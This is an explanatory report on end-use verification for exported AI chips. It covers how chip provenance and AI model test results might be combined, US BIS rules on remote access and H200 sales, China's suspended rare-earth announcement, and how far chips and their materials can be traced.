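# End-use verification for AI: combining model performance data with the provenance of chips and their materials

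## What is end-use verification, and what would the two kinds of data add?

End-use verification means gathering evidence on whether an exported item serves the purpose that its buyer declared. This has long been a problem for dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military applications. It now extends to AI chips, the specialised processors that companies use to train and run large AI models. Two kinds of data might help. Performance data is AI models' results on tests of what they can do. Provenance data is the documented origin and history of the chips, including their materials, manufacture, owners and locations.

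In a hypothetical case, a data centre in Malaysia has bought 2,000 Nvidia H100s, a common AI chip, and its operator declares that they serve civilian customers: a bank, a hospital group and a university. An official at the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that runs export controls on dual-use goods, wants to know whether that is true. The concern behind her question is real. In the mid-2020s, companies headquartered in China could not lawfully buy the most advanced chips but apparently could rent time on them in data centres elsewhere, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). BIS responded with a rule on such renting, in force since 19 November 2026 according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that a duty to get a licence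 can arise years after the sale if the data centre changes how it uses its chips.

So the official has to check something that can change without a single chip leaving its rack.

### Location, user and use

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) divides verification into three kinds. Verifying *end location* means confirming that the chips remain in authorised places. Verifying the *end user* means checking whether the entity that acquires the chips, or gets access to their computing power, is legitimate. Verifying *end use* means checking whether anyone is using that computing power for a prohibited purpose. The paper sets a fairly high bar for verification, requiring enough information to settle "with a high degree of confidence" whether a violation occurred.

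The use of chips can change while their location and user stay the same. The university in the Malaysian case might be real and have passed every background check, and one of its laboratories might still use its computing time for drug discovery in May and for chemical weapons in June.

Lawyers use these terms more loosely. They describe the November rule as an end-use control, but it depends largely on where a customer or its ultimate parent is headquartered, which in Avellar and Grunewald's terms is a question about the end user. BIS's January 2026 rule on chip sales to China also refers to non-military use, which concerns end use itself.

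It is also the hardest of the questions to answer. Avellar and Grunewald use their own judgement, not trials, to rate ten checks that could be in place within about a year. They rate three of their six location checks "high" for effectiveness, but their two end-use checks "low" and "medium". The low-rated check compares a customer's declared use with public records of its business. It would flag a small biology laboratory that uses a huge amount of computing, but not a front company whose line of business fits its declared use. The medium-rated check audits how much computing a cloud provider has supplied to each customer, based on the provider's logs and bills. Neither check examines what the chips compute. Avellar and Grunewald add that some of the most worrying uses, such as weapons development, may not need exceptional amounts of computing, so even an accurate count could miss them.

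### Chips, models and how to measure them

The chips do very large amounts of arithmetic. An AI model consists mostly of a long list of numbers called *weights*. *Training* sets the weights by processing data in batches and adjusting them a little after each batch. This often takes weeks or months on hundreds or thousands of chips at once. *Running* the model means using the finished weights to answer requests. Either job is called a *workload*.

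In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, a proposal for monitoring large training runs, Shavit (2023) warns that people can copy the file containing a trained model's weights undetectably and run the model on consumer graphics cards, because running a model requires much less communication between chips than training it does. Controlling the export of chips therefore does not automatically control the models trained on them.

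Two units of measurement come up constantly, and they are easy to confuse. FLOP, short for floating-point operations, is a count of the arithmetic done in a job. It is a total, like kilometres driven, whereas FLOP per second is a speed. Avellar and Grunewald give the conversion that an auditor would use:

FLOP = peak FLOP per second × utilisation × active seconds × number of chips

Utilisation is the share of its peak speed that a chip really achieves.

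US export rules grade the chips themselves by *total processing performance* (TPP). CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, glosses TPP as the number of operations a chip can perform per second. That is right as a first approximation, but the legal measure also takes account of the length in bits of the numbers that the chip processes:

TPP = peak operations per second, in trillions × bit length

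If TPP left out bit length, a chip could score higher just by working with shorter, less precise numbers. Shavit puts the H100 at about 10^15 (1,000 trillion) operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives a TPP of roughly 1,000 × 16 = 16,000. The November rule's threshold is 12,000,000 TPP. *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (The Vanguard USA, 2026), citing TechCrunch, equates that with about 750 H100s, which also works out to 16,000 each. The invented data centre, at 32,000,000 TPP, is well above the threshold if it rents all its capacity to companies the rule covers.

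At an assumed 40% utilisation, 750 such chips would perform about 3 × 10^17 operations a second. Shavit lists the training of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, at 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP, so the chips could repeat it in about twelve days. If they were instead used to answer questions from a bank's customers for those twelve days, the FLOP count might be much the same.

A *capability test* instead scores a model on tasks such as answering exam questions, solving programming problems or finding flaws in software. Here, performance data means these scores, not the speed of a chip. A high score is good evidence that the model can do the task, but a low score is weaker evidence that it can't, because a little further training on a narrow task (*fine-tuning*) may bring out abilities that the first test missed. Shavit therefore allows for tests in which the inspector fine-tunes the model before scoring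 it.

### From raw material to use

Each of the two kinds of data covers only part of the chain from mining the materials for a chip to the final use of an AI model.

| Link | What the official wants to know | Chip provenance | Model performance data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw material | Where did the substances in the chip come from? | Covers it, if suppliers kept records | No |
| Chip | Which factory made it, and who has held it since? | Covers it | No |
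| Data centre | Are these chips in this building? | Covers it | No |
| Workload | What are the chips computing? | No | No, unless something ties the tested model to the chips |
| Model | What can the model do? | No | Covers it |
| Use | Who relies on the model, and for what? | Names the chips' holder, not the model's users | Narrows the possibilities |

"Material provenance", as a label for the top half of this table, can mean either the origin of the substances in a chip (its silicon, its copper and small quantities of scarcer elements) or the history of the chip as a physical object, from the factory through every later holder. Regulators have reasons to care about the substances. China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM), for instance, licenses exports of rare earths and other controlled materials, and a licence can carry its own end-use conditions. But the name of the mine is close to useless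 to the official looking at Malaysia, because it doesn't help narrow down what the chip is computing.

The chip's history is more useful to her because it ties a particular serial number to a particular owner and building. Avellar and Grunewald describe how an auditor could follow a sample of chips through contracts, shipping papers and warehouse records, which they compare to the chain-of-custody schemes that certify sustainable commodities. The method is similar, but their paper trail begins with the manufacturer of the finished chip and leaves out its materials. They concede that companies can forge documents and that such checks would work mainly against actors of low to moderate sophistication. Many AI chips also have a feature called attestation, which lets them sign a statement of their identity that is harder to fake than a sticker.

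Even with a perfect history of all 2,000 chips, the official would not know what they compute. Shavit notes that training a model for social benefit takes the same hardware as training one for criminal misuse, and that the two jobs differ at most in their code and data. Even software built into the chip would face this difficulty. AI chips are also used for climate modelling and other scientific work, and Shavit sees no straightforward way to determine whether a given chip is training a neural network or doing something unrelated.

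He finds nuclear inspections encouraging. The same types of centrifuge can enrich uranium for power stations or for bombs, yet states built a system to check which they were doing. The comparison is helpful, but it makes the AI problem look easier than it is. An inspector can measure how far a sample of uranium has been enriched, which helps greatly in telling reactor fuel from bomb material. No capability score sorts models as clearly, because a model that is good at finding software flaws is useful both to a bank's security team and to criminals trying to rob the bank.

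Now suppose the official has no chip records, but the operator sends her excellent test results for a model it says it is running. She cannot tell whether that model is on those chips, whether five other models are running beside it, or who is sending the requests. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), a catalogue of possible checks, rates self-reported test results as highly feasible and says they could be in place in less than a year, but that they provide very little confidence on their own. Better testing would solve only part of the problem. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) notes that even after robust proof that a model scores below some threshold on a risk test, somebody still has to show that the threshold addresses the policy concern.

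Together, the two kinds of data would mostly help a verifier rule out uses. If she could account for every chip and match the chips' work to models she had tested, uses beyond those models' abilities would become implausible. A large block of chips with no matching model would be a reason to send an inspector. But the results would not tell her the purpose of the work. Even if they showed that the chips run only a translation model, which would exclude many uses, an army could still be using it to translate.

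There is a commercial argument for attempting it anyway. Baker and colleagues suggest that effective checks on how buyers use exported chips could replace some country-wide bans, which restrict harmless uses along with military ones. Shavit argued much the same in 2023 about the US controls on China.

### Has anyone proposed the full combination?

Shavit's design comes closest to combining the two kinds of data. It starts with a directory of chip owners. Monitors count the chips at the factories that make them, and each chip's unique number goes into the directory under its final owner's name when it reaches that owner. Until then, whoever last held a missing wafer or chip is responsible for it. Software on the chip then occasionally saves a snapshot of the weights in its memory. The owner keeps a record of each training run, and inspectors check that the recorded training would have produced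 the snapshot. The inspectors can then run agreed tests on the finished model, using computers that both sides trust. Custody records and test scores would then relate to the same training run.

But Shavit's design begins at the chip factory, so it doesn't cover where the materials come from. It checks compliance with rules about training, such as a limit on FLOP or on test scores, but not what people do with the weights afterwards. Shavit describes it as a high-level design with unsolved problems.

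Other proposals supply pieces that his lacks. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes using a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the weights, to show that the model somebody tested is the one they trained and later deployed. It estimates that this is one to four years away. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) comes closer to verifying end use. It proposes that hardware attached to the chips produce receipts for a deployed model's work, to prove that the model was evaluated and that particular safeguards, for example against military use, were in place. Proving that a safeguard against military use was in place falls short of proving civilian use, but it does concern how the model is used. Baker and colleagues aim to verify both that declared uses of AI chips comply with the rules and that there are no undeclared uses, which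 brings test results and the search for hidden chips into one framework. Their framework covers activity on the scale of thousands of chips over several months. They say that many of the technologies they describe still need to be built or stress-tested.

None of these covers every step from a chip's materials to the use of a model. There appears to be no published scheme that does, though the literature is young and scattered, so one may have been missed. For now, the full combination would have to be assembled from separate parts. Custody papers and capability tests are already in use, but weight snapshots and deployment receipts are still proposals.

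## Which laws already depend on what AI chips or materials are used for?

Under some rules in both the United States and China, whether a sale is lawful can depend on what somebody later does with the goods. The main American ones are a BIS policy statement from May 2025, a licensing policy from January 2026 on selling Nvidia's H200 chip to China, and the November 2026 rule on rented computing. China's is Announcement No. 61 of October 2025, which covers rare earths and which MOFCOM has suspended. All of these rules make companies produce information about customers or purposes, but none requires anyone to measure what an AI model can do.

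The American rules are part of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which require a licence for certain exports, onward shipments between foreign countries and transfers within a foreign country. Many of these requirements depend on the supplier's "knowledge" of a forbidden use. According to the law firm Jones Day in *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), knowledge includes awareness of a high probability of such use. A supplier with strong suspicions therefore can't plead ignorance just because it lacks proof.

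### Training models for weapons or military intelligence

BIS published its policy statement on 13 May 2025, the day it announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme for AI chips from the last days of the Biden administration. The statement created no new law. It explained how BIS would apply its existing "catch-all" controls, under which even goods that normally need no licence require one if the exporter knows of certain uses, to the training of AI models. The uses in question are weapons of mass destruction and military intelligence. The countries are Macau and the members of Country Group D:5, which is the EAR's list of more than 20 countries under a US arms embargo, China among them. (Below, "restricted companies" are those with their headquarters, or their ultimate parent's headquarters, in one of these places.)

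Under the statement, a supplier may need a licence to sell chips to a foreign cloud provider if the supplier knows that the provider will use them to train a model for a restricted company, and that the model will serve one of those uses. A cloud provider that already has the chips may need a licence before using them for such training. An American who only helps with the training, for example as a contractor, may also need one.

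Whether the statement applies depends on what people know about how the model will be used. A chemistry model good enough to help design nerve agents falls outside it if a drug company ordered the model and nobody knows of a worse purpose, while a mediocre model falls inside it if a weapons laboratory in a restricted country placed the order. BIS did not specify what would prove which case an exporter is in. It issued separate guidance on warning signs, which National Law Review notes encouraged exporters to look more closely at data centres above 10 megawatts. A data centre's size is easy to check but is weak evidence of its purpose.

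### H200 sales to China

Until January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) presumed that it would refuse licences to sell chips of this class to China. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) introduced case-by-case review for chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's H200 qualifies for this review. National Law Review puts its TPP at 15,832, the same as the H100's. Nvidia's newer B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, well above the limit.

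Several conditions in the Federal Register text are meant to protect American buyers. For instance, shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half the amount shipped for use in the United States. Two other conditions concern how the chips are used. The transaction must comply with existing controls on military users and uses, and the Chinese recipient must screen its own customers to keep unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely. However, the recipient may well profit from lax screening.

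The policy requires an independent laboratory in the United States to test every shipment before export, to confirm that the chips perform as the licence application claims. This would catch a seller who shipped a faster chip under a slower chip's licence. The test involves no AI model, so it does not measure AI capability, and its result would be the same whatever the chips were later used for.

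### The November 2026 rule: who gets how much computing

The rule on rented computing, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), is broader than either of these. Its new section, EAR 744.24, requires a licence when a supplier knows that advanced chips, or servers containing them, will go to a foreign data centre that provides restricted companies with more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP. The rule lists uses that worry the agency, including weapons of mass destruction, cyber-espionage, theft of algorithms and "weaponized disinformation", but the licence requirement doesn't depend on any of them.

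Before this rule, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS had held since a January 2009 advisory opinion that renting out computing capacity was not subject to export controls at all, and had reaffirmed this in 2014. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) questions whether BIS has the statutory authority for every part of the new rule.

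Aggregate TPP is simply the sum over all the chips in a group. With *n* chips of each type:

aggregate TPP = *n*₁ × TPP₁ + *n*₂ × TPP₂ + …

BIS did not translate the threshold into hardware, so National Law Review worked it out from the manufacturers' performance figures:

| Hardware | Approximate TPP per unit | Units needed to exceed 12,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
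| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |
| Nvidia GB200 rack (72 B200 chips) | 2,592,000 | 5 |
| Nvidia GB300 rack (72 B300 chips) | 3,888,000 | 4 |

The threshold applies to the computing that restricted companies can use, not to the data centre's total computing. The hypothetical Malaysian data centre, which has 2,000 H100s, would cross it by giving restricted companies access to 758 of them, or 38%. Some law firms describe the condition as computing supplied to "companies", and others as computing supplied to "a company". The difference could determine whether an operator with ten small Chinese customers has to count their computing together or separately.

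The threshold also doesn't depend on how long the chips are used, because TPP is a speed. A customer that rents 800 H100s for a weekend appears to be over the limit, while one that rents 700 for three years appears to be under it, even though the second could do nearly 480 times as much arithmetic at equal utilisation. Auditing the total FLOP supplied to each customer, as Avellar and Grunewald suggest, would therefore measure something the rule doesn't limit, although the same logs would show how many chips each customer had at once.

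BIS adds up capacity across "linked data centers", so an operator can't avoid the rule by spreading a customer over several buildings. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), from the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes these as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. The link may be purely digital, so 500 H100s near Kuala Lumpur and 300 in Brazil could count together if the operator runs them as one pool. An inspector who counted the chips in only one building could miss the violation.

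The headquarters condition applies to subsidiaries anywhere, so a Singapore company with a parent in Shanghai is a restricted company. The condition is a crude proxy for the uses that BIS fears. A Chinese hospital chain that wants 800 H100s to read X-rays would trigger the licence requirement. A criminal group with no tie to a restricted country could rent the same chips to write malware without triggering it. BIS reviews licence applications case by case, so it can still consider purpose at that stage and could approve the hospital chain's application.

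BIS also reinterpreted an older control. Since 2023, section 744.23 has required a licence for advanced chips "for an entity" with headquarters in a restricted country. BIS now says this always covered data centres where a restricted company remotely uses more than 50% of the total computing. Holland & Knight reports that BIS advises companies that violated the control to disclose this voluntarily. As BIS describes it, the older control has no minimum size, so it could apply to a centre with 100 H100s if a Chinese company uses 60 of them. At the Malaysian centre, the new threshold applies at 758 chips and the older control above 1,000.

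### Models trained for somebody else

A restricted company might avoid renting chips by paying a foreign developer to train a model for it. BIS addressed this in the preamble, quoted by Holland & Knight, which extends the licence requirement to a data centre whose customer is not itself restricted but is "training SI models for, or participating in the training of SI models for" a restricted company, or providing it with models.

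This part of the rule comes closest to the problem of linking chips to models. Suppose a Malaysian developer rents 900 H100s and sells a finished model to a company in Shenzhen. To decide whether the requirement applies, the data centre's operator has to know where the model went, which it couldn't learn from any record of the chips. But it doesn't have to know what the model can do, because the requirement covers a model that recommends recipes as well as one that finds flaws in banking software.

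BIS made one software exception to the requirement, for computing that serves only a "commercial recommender system", such as the software an online shop uses to suggest products. The definition, as WilmerHale quotes it, requires such a system to be "exclusively designed and exclusively used" to rank, filter or suggest commercial products, services or content. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) adds that systems that generate text, images, software or other new content do not qualify.

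Here the law does depend on what the chips compute. The supplier must file a report with BIS naming the customer, the aggregate TPP provided and the checks it performed, but it doesn't have to submit the software for testing. The word "exclusively" makes the claim hard to check, because a customer could run a recommender system on the chips during the day and train a language model on them at night. An inspector could fairly easily confirm that the recommender system runs by watching it make recommendations, but ruling out every other use requires an account of all the chips' computing time. Shavit's doubts about telling one kind of computation from another apply fully here.

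Katten also noticed an apparent contradiction. The preamble lets operators that serve recommender systems continue for 90 days before they need a licence, although the exclusion is supposed to exempt them. Katten advises confirming that the exclusion is available before relying on it.

### When the use changes after delivery

BIS treats a change from a permitted use to a prohibited one as a new transfer inside the country, so that the licence requirement applies even after the sale. If the bank in the Malaysian example cancels its contract in 2028, the operator needs a licence before a Chinese company's subsidiary can take over 800 of the chips. According to Morrison Foerster, this is true whether or not the operator took part in the original sale. WilmerHale found no exception for data centres that American companies run abroad, though National Law Review notes that the text doesn't cover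 chips installed in the United States.

Suppliers that ship without a licence must now warn the recipient in writing that such a change would need authorisation, so the recipient can't claim not to have known. The warning doesn't help BIS detect a change, because the owner or operator has the duty to apply and would often be the only one to know that the customers had changed. National Law Review (2026) suggests that suppliers consider whether their own procedures could detect a change of use after delivery. This would be new work for suppliers that don't track their chips after selling them.

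Data centres that were already serving restricted companies at a significant scale have 90 days from 19 November 2026, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". This is a sharp change from guidance that the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) issued in May on licences for companies with parents in restricted countries, which did not require bona fide data-centre operators to stop using the chips they held. WilmerHale notes that BIS did not define "significant" for this purpose, although it seems to mean the 12,000,000 threshold, and did not identify the exact prohibition that such a licence would lift.

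### The evidence BIS expects

To show that it did not know of a prohibited use, a supplier must obtain information about the data centre's checks on its customers and be able to give it to BIS. Those checks must cover whether anyone in a restricted country directly or indirectly owns or controls a customer. National Law Review describes this as two layers of due diligence, because the supplier has to know its customer's customers. If the data centre won't or can't answer, the supplier is presumed to know of a prohibited use unless it resolves the doubt before shipping.

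The presumption gives data centres a strong reason to cooperate, because one that stays silent may be unable to find a seller. But the evidence consists of company registers, ownership charts and the customers' own statements, which would work better against a subsidiary with a traceable parent than against a front company with good legal advice. Katten advises operators to go further by collecting "use-case representations, including model-training uses" from customers and securing contractual rights to audit them. If that becomes common practice, private contracts will contain more information about use than BIS has asked for.

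BIS added a licence requirement for Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil that applies regardless of use, because it considers the risk of diversion there too high. (Holland & Knight also lists the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for preapproved entities, but BIS's summary names only the five.) The official from the Malaysian example would therefore see a licence application for any new chips going to that data centre, unless the operator or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States, in which case the supplier only has to file monthly reports.

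Those reports provide limited provenance data. National Law Review lists their contents as the parties and their ultimate parents, the destination, any additional end users, the product, its TPP, the quantity and the date. The list doesn't include serial numbers, so a regulator could use the reports to estimate how many H100s a company should have, but not to tell whether a particular H100 is one of them. The rule also tightens the checks that chip factories must make on the companies whose designs they manufacture.

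### China's rule on rare earths

In Announcement No. 61, dated 9 October 2025, MOFCOM applied a similar idea to materials. Companies outside China would need a Chinese licence to ship certain goods between foreign countries if controlled rare earths from China made up at least 0.1% of the goods' value. The listed goods are mainly powerful magnets and sputtering targets, which are blocks of material that chip factories use to deposit thin films. A foreign-made target worth $10,000 would fall under the rule if it contained $10 worth of Chinese terbium. MOFCOM also claimed control over listed goods made abroad with Chinese rare-earth technology, with no minimum share.

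The United States has long made comparable claims over foreign goods with American contents, but normally only when those contents exceed 10% or 25% of the value, depending on the destination. BIS dropped even that allowance in the November rule for cases where the supplier knows of a prohibited use. In both cases, a company that ships a foreign product has to know where its components came from, and a threshold as low as 0.1% would require records that many manufacturers have never kept.

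MOFCOM then sorted applications by use. It would in principle refuse those for military users and for weapons of mass destruction. It would decide case by case on materials for research on AI with potential military applications, and on materials for developing or producing logic chips at 14 nanometres and below, memory chips with 256 or more layers, and the equipment and materials to make them. (Figures such as "14 nanometres" name generations of manufacturing technology, with smaller numbers for newer ones.) Nvidia's H100 is made with a 4-nanometre-class process, so the 2,000 chips in the Malaysian data centre are of the kind whose production MOFCOM wanted to review.

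An engineer can establish whether a factory works at 14 nanometres by looking at its products. The phrase "potential military applications" is far vaguer. MOFCOM set no limit on training compute, named no benchmark and gave no list of military tasks. Nearly any general-purpose model has some potential military application, so the phrase, read literally, would cover most AI research. MOFCOM's officials would have had wide discretion to decide which of that research mattered.

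Chinese licensing officials would have had to decide from documents. Applicants for Chinese dual-use licences ordinarily provide the contract, a technical description of the goods, and certificates stating the end user and the end use. End users must promise not to change the use without permission, which resembles the American rule on changes after delivery. Announcement 61 also required exporters to give the next recipient a compliance notice. None of these documents would include test results for a model. A materials supplier could hardly provide them anyway, since years and several companies may separate a sputtering target from a model trained on the finished chip.

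After a trade truce between the two governments, MOFCOM suspended the announcement in November 2025 until 10 November 2026. The provisions on foreign-made goods were due to start on 1 December 2025, so they have never applied. In November 2026, MOFCOM extended the suspension to 10 January 2027. The 2025 suspension left in place China's April 2025 licensing requirement for direct exports of seven rare earths. Two months is a very short extension for companies planning their record-keeping, because they can't reconstruct the origin of materials in products they have already shipped.

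### The control on model weights that BIS removed

Only one American rule made a licence depend on a property of the AI model itself, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) never enforced it. That rule, BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), or the AI Diffusion Rule, introduced a control on the weights of "certain advanced closed-weight dual-use AI models". Closed-weight models are those whose developers don't publish the weights. Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026) describes the framework as taking account of "the quantity of compute power or performance of the AI model", but the control on weights had no capability test. It covered closed-weight models trained with more than 10^26 operations, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025).

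BIS removed this control in November 2026 along with the rest of the AI Diffusion Rule, including the rule's limits for different groups of countries and its authorisation scheme for trusted data centres. Comparing the old limit on weights with the new limit on rented chips gives an idea of how differently they work. A customer just over the new threshold has 758 H100s. At the 40% utilisation assumed earlier, they perform about 3 × 10^17 operations a second, so reaching 10^26 would take:

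10^26 ÷ (3 × 10^17) ≈ 3.3 × 10^8 seconds, or more than ten years

The new rule applies to much smaller customers than the weights control would have, but it doesn't control the finished weights. The old control no longer applies to a company that trains a model in the United States and sends the weights to China, even if the model took 10^26 operations to train, though the controls on weapons and military intelligence could still apply. The clause on supplying models to restricted companies covers part of this gap, but it does so by controlling the chips in foreign data centres rather than the model.

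There are decent reasons for writing the law this way. BIS usually has to decide whether to allow a chip export before the buyer has trained anything on the chip, so there is no model to test. A supplier can also find out a headquarters address and a number of chips, and a court can understand them. A capability threshold would need a list of dangerous tasks, a score for each and somebody to run the tests, and regulators would have to revise it whenever models improved.

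Those reasons are much weaker once the chips are in use. When an operator applies to serve a new customer, or claims that its chips are used only to recommend products, there may well be a model to examine. Case-by-case review seems to allow BIS to ask for test results. But the published conditions don't specify which tests to run or what score would be acceptable, so a company that volunteered its results would be guessing at what they prove.

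## Can a chip be traced to its materials and its factory?

An investigator can often trace an AI chip to the factory that made it, because the manufacturing process leaves physical signs in the chip and the factory keeps records of each batch. Tracing the chip's materials back to a mine is much harder, because refiners purify them and mix supplies from several sources. Some of the materials most important to chipmaking also never end up in the chip.

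### Where the controlled materials are

China's suspended Announcement 61 concerns seven rare earths, which the Foundation for American Innovation's *Tough Rocks* (2025) lists as samarium, gadolinium, terbium, dysprosium, lutetium, scandium and yttrium. Chipmakers depend on them mostly because their machines use them. Geopolitechs (2025), a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, gives several examples. Dysprosium helps magnets keep their strength at high temperatures in lithography machines, which print circuit patterns onto silicon wafers, and in ion implanters, which fire charged atoms into the silicon. Yttrium compounds line the chambers of plasma etching machines, where they resist corrosion by fluorine. These linings wear out, so a factory has to keep buying them. The factory also uses up sputtering targets, but part of each target ends up on the wafer as a thin film.

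Chipmakers mix germanium into the silicon in parts of some advanced transistors, so an AI processor can contain a little of it. Gallium is more common in other kinds of chips, such as power converters and the lasers that send data through optical cables. A data centre would also have these, but outside its AI processors.

Neither gallium nor germanium is among the seven, so Announcement 61 would not cover them however much a product contained. China controls their export directly instead. Voice of America (2026) reports that MOFCOM extended the suspension of its ban on selling both metals to the United States until 27 January 2027. Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund, a Washington think tank, told the broadcaster that general licensing requirements remain, as does a separate prohibition on exports to American military users or for military purposes.

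### What the 0.1% threshold would catch

Whether a product meets the threshold depends on which value one divides by. Geopolitechs uses the value of a foreign-made item on the rule's own list, such as a magnet. The Foundation for American Innovation applies the threshold to any manufactured good anywhere, such as a German military drone with Chinese rare earths in its motors. The first reading is more specific about how the annex works and is probably better, but it's worth calculating the share under both.

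Share = mass of Chinese controlled rare earth × price per kilogram ÷ value of the item

Every price and quantity in this calculation is an assumption, chosen for round numbers. Suppose that dysprosium costs $300 a kilogram and that a 2-kilogram magnet, worth $200, is 2% dysprosium by weight. The magnet then contains 40 grams of dysprosium, worth $12. Suppose also that a $100 million lithography machine contains 500 of these magnets, and that an AI processor costs $25,000. The table sets an upper limit on the processor's dysprosium, far above any realistic amount, by treating its die (the piece of silicon that carries the circuits) as solid dysprosium the size of an H100's die.

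| Item | Assumed value | Chinese dysprosium | Value of dysprosium | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magnet | $200 | 40 g | $12 | 6% |
| Lithography machine | $100 million | 20 kg | $6,000 | 0.006% |
| AI processor | $25,000 | 5.4 g | $1.62 | 0.006% |

The magnet is 60 times over the threshold, and less than a gram of Chinese dysprosium would have been enough to put it over. The machine is far below the threshold even on the broad reading, and both it and the processor would stay below if dysprosium cost five times as much. A rule based on share of value therefore covers components in which the rare earth makes up enough of the value, but no longer covers the material once those components are built into a much more expensive product.

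Geopolitechs cites a person familiar with the lithography company ASML, who said it was nonetheless preparing for a requirement to get Chinese approval before re-exporting products that contained Chinese rare earths. On the assumed figures, complete machines would fall below the 0.1% threshold, but a spare magnet shipped by itself would not. If the magnet was made in China, the calculation would be unnecessary, because the announcement also covers listed Chinese goods that a foreign company re-exports.

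### Following a material through a refinery

The 0.1% calculation assumes that somebody knows which dysprosium is Chinese. Companies that trace commodities have three main ways to support such a claim.

The strictest method is to keep material from different sources physically separate at every step. A refinery has to run separate batches and clean its equipment between them, which is expensive. Under *mass balance*, the refinery may mix its supplies as long as it doesn't sell more certified material than it bought. The cheapest method is a paper declaration, where each supplier states the origin and the next company passes the statement on. A magnet maker several sales removed from the refinery may be repeating a claim it can't check.

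Mass balance works well enough for a buyer who wants to support a particular mine, but it misstates what a product physically contains. Suppose a refinery blends 60 kilograms of Australian dysprosium with 40 kilograms of Chinese dysprosium. Under mass balance, it could sell 60 kilograms of the mixture with Australian certificates. A magnet made from that certified dysprosium would contain 16 grams of the Chinese metal, worth $4.80 or 2.4% of the magnet's value. For the Chinese metal to be less than 0.1% of the magnet's value, it would have to make up less than about 1.7% of the blend.

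Laboratory tests can sometimes show whether ore came from a particular mine, because deposits differ in their minerals, trace impurities and proportions of *isotopes*, which are atoms of the same element with different masses. Germany's geological survey, the BGR, developed a method that uses these differences to test whether a shipment of tin, tantalum or tungsten ore matches the mine on its papers. Analysts need reference samples from that mine and must test the ore before a smelter processes it.

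Rare-earth refining destroys much of this evidence. The proportions of rare earths in an ore help identify its origin, but separation plants pull those elements apart, and purification then removes most of the impurities. Isotope ratios survive better, because chemical separation treats the isotopes of one element almost identically. But scandium, yttrium and terbium each have only one natural isotope, so three of the seven controlled elements have no ratio to measure. Neodymium, the main rare earth in most strong magnets, has isotope ratios that vary usefully between deposits, but it isn't one of the seven, and the dysprosium in the same magnet may come from a different mine.

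Blending makes the origin of a metal even harder to trace. A mixture of metal from two mines has an isotope ratio between theirs, which could match the ratio of a third mine that supplied none of it. A laboratory result might therefore contradict a declaration of origin, but it would seldom prove one for refined and blended rare earths.

The longest-running effort to make manufacturers trace minerals is the US conflict-minerals law, section 1502 of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. It requires companies listed on American stock exchanges to investigate whether tin, tantalum, tungsten or gold in their products came from the Democratic Republic of the Congo or its neighbours. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, estimated in 2015 that about two-thirds of the companies in the first round of filings could not tell. Of the few that traced minerals to the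 region, none could determine whether those minerals had financed armed groups. In 2024, the office found that the disclosure rule had not improved peace and security in the eastern Congo.

That last finding is about the policy's effect on a war, so it shouldn't count heavily against tracing as a technique. The 2015 result is more relevant here, because even companies that had established the origin couldn't answer the question Congress cared about.

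Auditors of conflict minerals concentrate on smelters because there are far fewer of them than mines or manufacturers. Refining is a similar bottleneck for rare earths, but most of it is done in China. The Foundation for American Innovation says China's share of refining is even larger than its share of mining. China's commerce ministry (MOFCOM) could inspect the refineries itself, but American officials would need China's permission to audit them.

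### A signed record from the chip's maker

The evidence improves once the material has become a chip. A *hardware bill of materials* is a structured list of the parts in a piece of hardware and where they came from. Despite the name, it doesn't have to trace those parts back to raw materials.

AMD offers these records through a service for its own chips. A customer scans a barcode or enters a serial number and receives a file that can include the production lot, the wafer, the factory's location and the coordinates of the die on the wafer. AMD signs the file with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. If a smuggler changed the factory's name, the check would fail. The service can also compare a file that someone already has with AMD's records.

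AMD's signed file is much harder to forge than a supplier's letter, because a forger would have to steal AMD's key or corrupt its records. However, none of the fields AMD gives as examples names a mine or a refinery, so the file wouldn't help with the 0.1% calculation. The signature also doesn't tie the file to a physical chip, so a dealer could print a genuine chip's serial number on a different chip and hand over a valid record.

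The record also comes from a maker that wants to be identified. In the hardest cases, companies hide who ordered a chip, and an investigator may have to open the chip.

### TSMC's dies in Huawei's processor

Engineers usually take a chip apart by removing its packaging, photographing the die and then cutting through it to examine the layers under an electron microscope. The dimensions of the transistors and wiring differ between manufacturers and generations of technology, so an experienced laboratory can often tell who made a die and by which process. The Canadian company TechInsights does this commercially. In 2023, according to Geopolitechs, it identified the processor in a new Huawei phone as a 7-nanometre chip made by the Chinese manufacturer SMIC.

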